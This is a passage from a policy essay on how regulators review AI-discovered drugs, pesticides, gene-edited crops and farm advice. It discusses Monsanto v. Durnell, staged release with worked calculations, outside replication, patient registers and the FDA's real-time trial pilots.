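Funding also limits how closely the EPA can review pesticides. According to the EPA's *FY25 PRIA Annual Report* (2026), the agency's ability to meet its legal deadlines depends on application fees and on annual funding of at least $166 million for the pesticide programme. Congress provided about $138 million in fiscal 2025, 17% less. If AI helps companies produce more candidates, the EPA's workload could further outgrow its staff.

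### How the EPA plans to use AI

The EPA hopes to use AI for some of this work. It had 18 publicly reported uses of AI in August 2024, according to *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025). The strategy also proposed having AI screen scientific studies for quality and write summaries and evaluations of some of the studies that pesticide applicants must submit.

Much of this was still a plan in April 2026. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) compared the EPA's ambitions with its inventory of AI uses, which by then had 82 entries, including pilots and retired projects. A tool to extract data from pesticide registration documents was not yet in use. The EPA had deployed only one system that it classed as high-impact, a tool that helps choose which hazardous-waste sites to inspect.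 Many of the other uses were routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents.

E&E News' *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* reports on an internal inventory that lists two tools that would bring AI closer to safety decisions. One would help chemists find data on a chemical and similar ones. The other, EcoVault, would summarise scientific studies for staff in the office that handles chemicals and pesticides.

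Extracting numbers is the safer use because a reviewer can compare them with the original table. An AI evaluation of a study is harder to check because, as with Elsa's summaries, a reviewer may not notice what is missing. Before deployment, the EPA could measure how often the tool misses flaws by testing it on old studies whose flaws EPA scientists have already found.

### Two EPA methods that replace animal tests

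The EPA has also begun to replace some animal tests with methods that do not depend on AI. On 27 August 2026 it announced two of these, which National Law Review's *EPA Announces Two Scientific Advances Designed to Modernize Safety Reviews* (2026) summarises. For surfactants, the chemicals that make soaps and detergents work, the agency updated its method of predicting lung irritation from tests on three-dimensional human airway tissue. For some pesticides, it will calculate the oral toxicity of the finished product from its ingredients using an international formula:

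100 / toxicity of the mixture = sum of (percentage of each ingredient / toxicity of that ingredient)

Toxicity here is measured by the estimated dose that kills half of the test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a higher number means a less toxic product. For example, if 10% of a product is an ingredient with a lethal dose of 300 and the rest is practically harmless, the product's lethal dose is about 3,000.

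The EPA and a federal health institute checked the formula against nearly 700 pesticide products and found that it reliably identifies those with very low oral toxicity. This is good evidence for using it to clear such products without further animal tests. The formula assumes that the ingredients do not make each other more poisonous, and it covers only the immediate effects of swallowing a product. It also requires a toxicity figure for each ingredient, which a newly designed active ingredient lacks until someone tests it or accepts a model's estimate.

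### Gene-edited crops

The United States and Europe regulate edited crops very differently. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture considers whether an edited plant could become a pest, and many need no permit. The EPA oversees any pesticide the plant produces. The FDA invites developers to consult it about food safety but does not require it.

The EU still regulates edited crops under its law on genetically modified organisms, because its highest court ruled in 2018 that the law covers them. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on a regulation for plants made with new genomic techniques, which include gene editing. The regulation's main rules would apply two years after it enters into force, so breeders could not use them before 2028.

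The EU regulation would create two categories of edited plants. Category 1 would cover plants with a limited number of changes (at most 20 in the European Commission's original proposal) that could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. Once a national authority had verified that a plant belonged in this category, the plant would be exempt from the risk assessment and most of the labelling required for genetically modified crops, although seed packets would still carry a label. All other edited plants would be in category 2 and still need authorisation.

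The negotiators excluded herbicide tolerance and the production of known insecticidal substances from category 1. BioHeuris's herbicide-resistant rice and sorghum would therefore need full authorisation in the EU, while American authorities do not class them as genetically modified. The exclusion is sensible because both traits have effects outside the field. For other traits, the number of edits is a convenient legal test but a poor measure of risk, since a single change in the right gene can change a plant drastically.

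### The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, but it exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. A drug company that builds a molecule generator for its own laboratory therefore appears to have no duties under the Act for that system, however many molecules it designs.

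The exemption does not cover a general-purpose language model just because scientists use it, so Google would still have its duties for Gemini even if it built Co-Scientist on it. A research system would lose the exemption if its owner started using it to guide patients' treatment. It is less clear whether the exemption covers discovery software that a company sells to others, because the Act does not define scientific research.

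For medicines and pesticides, the exemption does little harm, because other laws govern the products. The exemption does not cover farm advice software, which is not a research tool. But the Act does not list agronomic advice as a high-risk use, so most of its demanding requirements, such as risk management and human oversight, do not apply to that software.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell* and the role of lawsuits

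Lawsuits can act as a late check on a product because people it harms have a reason to look for evidence and courts can make a company hand over documents. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court limited this check for pesticides. John Durnell used Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate herbicide, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury agreed that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label and awarded him $1.25 million, according to Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

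The Supreme Court reversed the verdict by seven votes to two. FIFRA bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones, and the Court had already held in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* that a state-law duty to warn counts as a labelling requirement. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that federal law required the manufacturer to use the label the EPA had approved, and the EPA had repeatedly approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. A state duty to add the warning was therefore an additional requirement, which federal law overrode.

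Durnell argued that Missouri law matched federal law because both required an adequate warning. Kavanaugh replied that this comparison was too general, because Congress had given the EPA the job of deciding which warnings are adequate. Durnell also asked what would happen if evidence of harm appeared after approval. The majority answered that manufacturers must report such evidence, the EPA can demand more, and anyone else can bring it to the agency.

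Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued in her dissent that the real federal requirement is the ban on selling a "misbranded" pesticide, one whose label is misleading or lacks a necessary warning. In her view, registration is only initial evidence that a label complies. She cited a Roundup label approved in 1999. The EPA later found that the product could leak or spray onto users who followed the instructions, and it fined Monsanto for misbranding even though the company had used the approved label, Texas A&M AgriLife reports.

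Jackson's example shows that the EPA can approve an inadequate label, so the majority's answer works only if the agency learns of new evidence and acts on it. That could be a problem for new products, because a company knows far more about its molecule than anyone else, and an EPA reviewer with too little time may not press for more data.

The majority also argued on practical grounds that, without a single national label, juries in different states could demand conflicting warnings on the same bottle. The conflict can also be less direct. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) compares the case to one in which a state requires a bigger cut in emissions than federal law does. A company can obey both laws by meeting the stricter one, but it then bears a burden that federal officials chose not to impose.

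Farmers can still sue over false claims about how well a pesticide works, since the EPA does not review those claims. *Durnell* was also only about warnings, so it leaves other kinds of lawsuit open. Durnell had separately claimed that Roundup was defectively designed and that Monsanto was negligent, but the jury rejected both claims, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026). Other plaintiffs may try similar arguments, though a design claim is harder to win because the plaintiff usually has to show that the product itself was too dangerous.

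States can still restrict a registered pesticide they consider unsafe, because FIFRA lets them regulate its sale and use, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted in an earlier case. They may have less power to require warnings. Thompson Hine's *Supreme Court Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) advises companies that the Supreme Court's decision may help them challenge cancer warnings under California's Proposition 65 when the EPA has reached a different conclusion about the chemical.

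Whether patients can sue over a drug's warnings can depend on whether the drug is brand-name or generic. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over the FDA-approved warnings on a brand-name drug, because its maker could have strengthened them without waiting for the agency's permission. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court blocked similar claims against makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand's label. Many of the old drugs that AI systems suggest for new uses are generic, so patients who take them may have no one to sue over a missing warning.

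No federal agency approves farm advice, so the rule in *Durnell* does not protect developers of software that gives it. But a farmer who sued would have to prove that the advice, not the weather, ruined the harvest, and software licences often limit the developer's liability. A new EU directive on defective products covers software sold after 9 December 2026. It excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, which would rule out most crop losses.

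### Where the gaps are

| Output | Outside review before release | Surveillance after release | Who can stop use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug target or ranking of molecules | None required | None | The company |
| New drug | Regulators review the company's studies | Company reports; reports from doctors and patients | Regulators; the company |
| Approved drug prescribed for a new use | None for the new use | Same reports, but no duty to track the new use separately | Doctor or patient; regulators can withdraw the drug for all uses |
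| Dietary supplement, US | None for most; a safety notice to the FDA for many new ingredients | Company must report serious harms | The company; the FDA, if it can show a danger |
| New pesticide | Regulators review the company's studies | Company reports; periodic re-evaluation | Regulators; US states can restrict sale or use |
| Gene-edited crop, US | Often none; food-safety consultation is voluntary | No routine system | The developer; regulators, if they find a hazard |
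| Gene-edited crop, EU | Authorisation as a genetically modified crop; only a status check for category 1 under the new regulation | Monitoring under current law | Regulators |
| Farm advice | None required | None required | The developer; the farmer can ignore it |

Regulators will review any drug that results from the first row, so that row matters less than it may appear to. But approved drugs in new uses, supplements, edited crops and farm advice can reach people with little or no new review.

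Farm advice gets the least review of the four, since the law generally requires no check before or after release. Pesticide law does require farmers in the United States and the EU to follow the product's label, so they would break the law by following an app that recommends more than the maximum dose. A farmer who reads the label could catch the mistake. For advice on fertiliser, irrigation or sowing dates, farmers usually have no approved label to compare it with.

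American supplement makers don't have to show that a product works, and most ingredients on the market before October 1994 need no safety notice. But the law limits supplements to ingredients such as vitamins, minerals, plants and amino acids, and companies may not claim that they treat a disease. A molecule that a model designed from scratch would not normally qualify, but a plant extract that a model picked from the literature could. Buyers of the extract would have no way of knowing how reliable the model was.

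Edited crops are subject to more safeguards in practice than the table suggests. Breeders test them for several seasons for their own reasons, and buyers may refuse a crop that performs badly. But these incentives do not cover effects on neighbours, such as herbicide resistance spreading to weeds.

A repurposed drug has already passed one full review, and a doctor must decide to prescribe it, but both safeguards are weaker when the drug is put to a new use. Doctors in the United States can prescribe an approved drug for a disease that the FDA never considered (off-label prescribing), although the company may not advertise that use. A doctor could therefore legally prescribe vorinostat for liver fibrosis based on Guan and colleagues' organoid experiment. The FDA approved vorinostat for a cancer, and cancer patients may accept side effects that would be unreasonable for someone with mild liver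 scarring who might take the drug for years.

Off-label prescribing is often good medicine, especially for rare diseases that no company will pay to study, but nobody has to record the results. If 500 doctors each tried an AI-suggested drug on two patients and it harmed 3% of them, 30 patients would be hurt, but hardly any doctor would see more than one case.

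## How staged release and independent review could work

A shared register of patients could reveal injuries that individual doctors would miss when prescribing an AI-suggested drug off-label. Registers are one of several safeguards that researchers and regulators have proposed or tried. Others apply before release, such as recording what the AI did or repeating its experiments elsewhere. Staged release means widening a product's use in steps, each depending on the results of the previous one. Most of these ideas predate AI drug design, so there is already some evidence of how well they work.

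### Recording what the AI did

A provenance record shows where a result came from. For an AI-designed molecule, it would list the model and its version, the training data, the tests used to guide the design, the number of candidates scored and the people who approved each step. The FDA and EMA already ask for traceable records in their shared principles. After the FDA's warning to Purolea, a legal briefing on Mondaq advised companies to keep audit trails showing that human reviewers find and fix gaps in AI-generated content.

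These records help reviewers notice when a company cites a prediction about a molecule from the same model that helped choose it. The number of candidates scored helps reviewers judge how much to discount the top candidate's score. If a drug later proves harmful, regulators can look up which other drugs the same model screened.

Software can log most of this cheaply, and drug manufacturers have worked under FDA rules on electronic audit trails since 1997. Companies that consider their rejected candidates and training data trade secrets could file these records confidentially with the FDA, as they already do with manufacturing details. However, reviewers couldn't tell from the records alone whether a prediction is right or whether the people who signed a document had read it.

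### Replication by an outside laboratory

In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. They did not name the studies, so outsiders could not check the claim. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology later did similar work in public, repeating 50 experiments from 23 papers. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the originals.

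Jeffrey Mogil and Malcolm Macleod proposed in 2017 that journals should not publish an animal study claiming a possible treatment until a larger, more rigorous experiment had confirmed it. A regulator could apply a similar rule to AI-generated candidates, requiring an outside laboratory to repeat the key experiment before the first human or field trial. This would catch flukes and mistakes peculiar to one laboratory. For ripasudil, the drug Robin suggested, it could also help settle the dispute over the size of the effect, if the new team chose its method of analysis in advance.

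Replication costs little compared with a trial. If repeating an experiment costs $200,000 and a Phase 2 trial costs $20 million, replication pays for itself by preventing one doomed trial in every 100, leaving aside the good drugs that a failed replication might wrongly stop. But it can be slow. The Reproducibility Project planned 193 experiments and took eight years to finish 50, partly because the original papers left out essential details. Replication also doesn't show whether the experiment was a good proxy for the disease.

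### Test data withheld from the developer

In a held-out test, an outside organisation keeps the answers and developers submit predictions. Researchers who predict protein structures have done this since 1994 in a contest called CASP, which uses structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. The 2020 contest convinced many biologists that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction model, was accurate.

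A newer series, the CACHE challenges, tests how well software finds molecules that bind to a protein. In the first one, 23 teams proposed 1,955 molecules for a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, and an independent laboratory tested them. Only 73 (3.7%) appeared to bind in the first round, and seven families of molecules remained after further tests. The protein was a hard target with no known binders, so the low rate does not represent all drug discovery, but it gives a fairer picture than a company's selected successes.

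The organiser has to limit how many times a developer can take the hidden test. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a toxicity model, each right 70% of the time, and the test has 100 compounds. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will score about 80% by luck. The main cost is producing new data, because a hidden test becomes less useful each time someone uses it.

Farming has long had a check like this. Before a new variety of a major crop can be sold in the EU, it normally has to go through official trials, usually over two years, that compare it with existing varieties. The trials delay sales, but they mean that breeders do not choose the comparison themselves.

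### Registers that follow users for years

Registers are the main way to find delayed harms, and they work best with a comparison group. The British Society for Rheumatology set one up in 2001 to follow patients taking a new class of arthritis drugs, along with similar patients on older treatments. Arthritis itself raises the risk of some diseases, so comparing these patients with healthy people would have been misleading.

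The FDA recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for gene therapies that insert themselves into a patient's DNA, because they might cause cancer long after treatment. Keeping in touch with people for that long is difficult. If 10% of the remaining patients drop out each year, a register of 10,000 will have about 2,060 left after 15 years. The patients who dropped out may also differ from those who stayed.

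There should also be a way to end a register. For decades, American patients could get clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells, only if their blood test results went into a central system. The FDA dropped that requirement in 2025 after concluding that it was no longer necessary and that its burden could keep patients from getting the drug.

### Who pays the reviewers

A reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In 2004 Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposed that drug companies pay a share of their revenue to a public institute that would commission trials. Italy adopted a smaller version a year later, charging companies 5% of their spending on promotion to fund independent research on medicines.

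The Health Effects Institute in the United States has a similar arrangement for air pollution. The EPA and the motor industry fund it jointly, and it chooses the researchers. When industry groups disputed a Harvard study linking fine particles to deaths, the institute had an outside team reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team confirmed the main finding. The result was harder to dismiss as biased because both the regulator and the industry had funded the work.

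A new FDA programme uses outside experts but gives them less independence. FDA (2026) announced the Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot in September. Under it, research institutions help companies prepare applications for first human trials, and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The institutions can be universities, contract research organisations or regulatory advisers, according to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*. Each applies to the pilot jointly with one company, and the FDA still decides whether the trial can start. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* reports that the agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs by 18 December 2026.

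The pilot may well improve applications, but the institutions are the companies' partners, so they aren't independent reviewers. The FDA says it may later accredit institutions that show good judgment. If companies could then choose among them, strict institutions might lose business to lenient ones. The FDA could avoid this by assigning an institution to each company and paying the institutions from a common fund.

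### A worked example of staged release

Suppose a new medicine saves 1 life a year for every 500 users, but kills 1 user in 2,000 soon after they start. If a million people start at once, it kills about 500 and saves 2,000 in the first year. A developer could instead give it to a monitored group of 10,000 for a year. In that group, the drug would save 20 lives and kill about 5 people, with a 99% chance of at least one death.

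Meanwhile, 990,000 people would go without the medicine, and about 1,980 of them would die whom it could have saved. The wait would prevent at most 495 deaths, if doctors learn from the first group how to recognise the people at risk and treat them differently. Staging would therefore lead to four times as many deaths as it could prevent.

The wait costs lives whether or not the harm exists, but it prevents deaths only if it does. So staging pays when:

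chance that the harm exists × deaths that waiting would prevent > lives lost by waiting

The table varies one or two of the figures at a time. The last column gives the lowest probability of harm, as estimated before release, that would justify waiting.

| Product | Length of wait | Lives lost by waiting | Deaths prevented if the harm exists | Staging pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
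| Original example | 1 year | 1,980 | 495 | Never |
| Harm is a tenth as bad as a death | 1 year | 1,980 | Equivalent of 50 | Never |
| Harm kills 1 user in 200 | 1 year | 1,980 | 4,950 | 40% |
| Harm appears within a month | 1 month | 165 | 495 | 33% |
| Benefit is 1 life per 20,000 users a year | 1 year | 50 | 495 | 10% |
| Same small benefit, harm appears after 3 years | 3 years | 149 | 495 | 30% |
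| Original benefit, harm appears after 3 years | 3 years | 5,940 | 495 | Never |

Staging the release of a highly effective medicine makes sense only if the wait is short or the possible harm is very serious. Even a modest suspicion of harm can justify delaying a product with a small benefit, such as a slightly better acne cream. If a valuable drug might cause harm that takes years to appear, it is better to release it and follow the early users in a register.

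Adding more stages has diminishing value. Suppose that after the first month, the developer expands access to 100,000 people for two months before releasing the medicine to everyone. This second stage could reveal a fatal harm affecting 1 user in 30,000, which the first would probably miss. But 300 people would die because of the delay, while the second stage would prevent at most 30 deaths.

Choosing which patients to treat first can considerably reduce the number of deaths caused by delaying a drug's full release. If half of the lives the drug would save are among the 100,000 sickest patients, treating them first halves the deaths caused by the delay. But these patients may react differently from healthier ones, so their results may not apply to the next group.

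These figures favour staging in one respect, because they are calculated as if a million people would otherwise start the drug on the same day. Doctors usually adopt new drugs gradually, so early users already serve as a first stage, but often nobody monitors them closely enough to learn from them. The figures also depend on detecting the harm in the first group, which is harder when the same illness is common among people not taking the drug.

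### Why one case does not establish a cause

Even when the first group has a 99% chance of including at least one harm from the drug, the chance of recognising it may be lower. If the harm is a heart attack, the group will also have many cases that the drug did not cause. A stopping rule deals with this by setting in advance the number of cases at which the developer must pause. The table shows the effect of the background rate when the drug adds an average of 5 cases to a group of 10,000.

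| Yearly rate without the drug | Cases expected without the drug | Cases expected with it | Pause at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 2 cases | 0.005% | 96% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 7 | 6 cases | 2% | 70% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 105 | 122 cases | 2% | 6% |

A single case of even a very rare disease is weak evidence that the drug caused it. In the first row, the chance of seeing a case without the drug is about 1%. But if monitors watch for 100 diseases that rare, there is a 63% chance that at least one case will appear by coincidence. A second case of the same disease is much more convincing. Doctors can also look for other clues, such as whether the problem goes away when the patient stops taking the drug.

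For common diseases, the first people to receive the product need a comparison group. If there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery can decide who gets it first, and the people still waiting can serve as that group. For the last row of the table, though, researchers would need about 640,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any reasonable first stage would be too small to detect that harm, so researchers would have to look for it in large sets of health records after release.

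### The FDA's real-time trials

In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that send it results while still running. AstraZeneca's is a Phase 2 trial of a treatment for mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's is a Phase 1b trial in a type of lung cancer. The agency and each company agreed beforehand on which signals the trial would report.

Usually, staff copy data from patient records into a separate system, then the company combines the data and sends it to the FDA. In the new trials, the data can go out as soon as staff enter it in the patient's record, Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania told Schell in *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*. An algorithm checks the data against the agreed criteria and forwards only the relevant safety signals and results, according to Becaris Publishing. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026)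 reports that the FDA does not collect all the patient-level data.

Staged release benefits from agreeing on warning signs in advance and letting an outside reviewer see them early. But a list agreed in advance can leave out a harm nobody anticipated, such as rofecoxib's heart risk in a trial designed to study the stomach.

In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), lawyers who help drug companies deal with the FDA, ask how the agency could discuss a signal with a company that is not supposed to know the results yet. They also ask what would happen if the FDA disagreed with the trial's own safety board. They warn that uncleaned data can be misleading and that checking it repeatedly can produce false conclusions.

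Checking a trial's results repeatedly as data accumulate raises the chance of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect, one check at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive. Five evenly spaced checks raise this to about 14%, and twenty to about 25%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at early checks. In one common scheme with five checks, the first result must have a p-value below 0.00001, and the last must be below about 0.04.

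Continuous monitoring needs methods that stay valid no matter when someone checks the data. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is seeking such methods through a programme called SURPASS, according to ExecutiveGov's *HHS Unveils SURPASS Program to Modernize Clinical Trials*. The programme launched on 30 September and asked for proposal summaries by 30 November, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026), so it has no results yet.

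The FDA hopes to eventually remove the pauses between trial phases. These pauses delay good drugs, but they also give harms that develop slowly time to appear in the first patients before more people take the drug. The law firm Akin notes in *FDA Makes Moves To Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm* (2026) that shorter gaps may require longer monitoring of patients.

So far the trials have shown only that the data link works. At the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing sites. The agency also proposed a wider pilot and, in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), asked the public how to measure how quickly safety signals are detected and what to compare the new trials with. Companies and academics replied that the objectives needed to be clearer, according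 to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. In November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that it remained to be shown whether real-time reporting would shorten development much.

### Adaptive licensing

Adaptive licensing stages the approval itself. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler, then senior medical officer at the European Medicines Agency, and his colleagues criticised the usual system for treating a drug as experimental one day and fully approved the next. They proposed approving a drug first for a small group of patients with great need, collecting more data, and then widening or narrowing the licence.

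The European Medicines Agency tried staged release between 2014 and 2016 under the name "adaptive pathways". It received 62 applications and chose 18 for detailed discussion. The pilot mainly gave companies early advice, so it could not show whether patients benefited.

In 2016 Courtney Davis and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that the approach would lower the standard of evidence at launch and that the promised later studies might never appear. Experience with the FDA's accelerated approval gives this objection some support. Of 46 uses of cancer drugs that received such approval between 2013 and 2017, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials after more than five years, though 63% had received full approval.

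Withdrawing a product is also slower than approving it. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A staged licence would work better if it expired automatically unless the company produced the required data. The company would then lose money by delaying, whereas now it often gains.

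### Why farms need regions, seasons and refuges

Agricultural products are better released by region than by farm, with similar untreated regions for comparison, because bees, pollen, water and pests move between fields. With most medicines, by contrast, one patient's treatment does not affect another patient. If a company treats 10,000 hectares scattered across a million, bees will find mostly untreated flowers. Treating the same area in one district would expose bees there to something closer to full commercial use.

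Each stage also has to last at least one growing season, and usually several. Tomašev and colleagues note that testing a crop for drought resistance takes real seasons in varied climates, however quickly AI designed the crop. They recommend starting with computation, then running small studies, and only later testing at full scale.

EU and US law already contain parts of such a system. A 2001 EU directive calls for genetically modified organisms to be released "step by step", with each increase in scale depending on an evaluation of the previous step. In the United States, a company generally needs a permit from the EPA to test an unregistered pesticide on more than 10 acres.

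Britain tested herbicide-tolerant crops on a larger scale between 1999 and 2003, before deciding whether to allow farmers to grow them commercially. Government-funded researchers divided about 200 fields in two, sowed one half with the modified crop, and counted weeds and insects in both. They found fewer weeds and butterflies with the modified beet and oilseed rape, but more weeds and more insects of many kinds with the modified maize. A trial that measured only yield would have missed these differences.

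A time limit on approval may not be enough to prevent damage. In 2016 the EPA approved new uses of the herbicide dicamba on tolerant soybeans and cotton for two years, and required an unsprayed strip, or buffer, to protect neighbours. In the first full season, dicamba injured an estimated 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soybeans, partly because it can evaporate after spraying and travel farther than the droplets a buffer is meant to catch. The EPA added restrictions and renewed the approval in 2018, but a federal court cancelled it in 2020. Allowing the new uses in only a few counties at first would probably have revealed the problem with far less damage.

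Slowing resistance requires a refuge, an area where pests can survive without exposure to the product. The EPA has required refuges since the 1990s for crops that make Bt, a group of insecticidal proteins. Suppose that 100 million insects live in a district, 5% of them in refuges, and that 1 in a million can survive Bt because it inherited a resistance gene from both parents. The Bt fields then have 95 survivors, and the refuges have 5 million ordinary insects. If they all mate at random, a survivor has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of mating with another survivor. Nearly all its offspring inherit only one copy of the gene, so Bt still kills them.

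Without refuges, the survivors mostly mate with each other and resistance spreads quickly. The pink bollworm became resistant to Bt cotton in India, where few farmers planted refuges, but remained susceptible for many years in Arizona, where farmers did plant them. Farmers lose some of their crop in refuges, so individual farmers are tempted to skip them. Refuges also work less well against herbicide resistance, because a weed often needs only one copy of a resistance gene to survive.

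Farm advice is the easiest product to release in stages. A developer can release an app in randomly chosen districts for a season and compare harvests and pesticide use there with those in other districts. If an error appears, the developer can correct the software overnight but can't recover pesticide that farmers have already applied.

### The case for lighter review

Supporters of lighter review argue mainly that delay kills people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 US law requiring proof that drugs worked had sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and that this harmed patients more than keeping bad drugs off the market helped them. In 2019 Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug regulators should accept for different diseases, given how deadly each one is. The usual limit is 2.5%. They arrived at about 25% for pancreatic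 cancer but under 2% for prostate cancer, which would make the usual limit too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

The argument about delay is strong once good evidence shows that a product works, but much weaker before then. By the FDA's typical figures, a drug entering Phase 2 has only about a 9% chance of getting through Phases 2 and 3. If the medicine in the worked example had the same chance of working, releasing it at the start of Phase 2 would save an expected 180 lives a year rather than 2,000, and could still kill 500 people.

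Extra checks on AI would largely duplicate existing work for new drugs and pesticides, because the law already requires tests of the finished product. This isn't the case for farm advice or new uses of old drugs.

Reviewers are also scarce. The FDA lost 3,500 employees to layoffs in 2025, according to TechTarget's *FDA moves toward real-time review of clinical trial data*. Good Morning America reports that when ABC News asked whether real-time trials would leave the agency enough time to review the data, officials said they were not concerned because safety was their "number one priority". That answer does not explain who will do the review. Charging developers would help pay for review, but training experienced toxicologists takes years. In the meantime, agencies would do better to concentrate on products with large or irreversible risks than to check everything lightly.

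### The case for stricter review

The first reason for stricter review is the volume of papers AI can produce. According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026), FARS, an AI system that runs computer experiments and writes research papers, produced over 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. If checking a paper takes a full working day, one such system would keep about ten reviewers busy every day of the week.

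Pal and Mueller built a tool that helps experts choose which papers to read, partly by using scores from an automated reviewer. They acknowledge that automated reviewers may repeat the errors of the systems they check. If the automated reviewer overlooks a flaw in a paper, the tool could direct experts away from that paper. Sending experts a random sample of papers as well would show how often this happens.

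However, few candidate molecules will reach regulators even if the number of papers grows sharply, because companies still have to make each one and pay for its trials. Farm advice and suggestions for new uses of old drugs don't have to go through these steps, so the argument about volume is strongest for them, and they also face the fewest legal requirements.

Reviewers and developers who rely on similar models may miss the same errors, though nobody has documented a case in which this put a harmful drug or pesticide on the market. Laboratory tests are a sensible precaution and are useful even if the models make different mistakes.

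Some ecological harms are irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues use climate intervention as an extreme example of why AI systems should not have unlimited permission to test ideas in the real world. Persistent pesticides raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because they can remain in groundwater after a stopping rule ends the spraying. A small first stage limits the amount released, but before any large field trial, regulators also need to test how long the chemical lasts.

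Refusing a new pesticide can do harm too, because farmers may keep using an older one that is worse for bees or for their own health. Regulators should compare the new product with what farmers would use without it. If the new product is much more persistent than the old one, that is a reason to wait.
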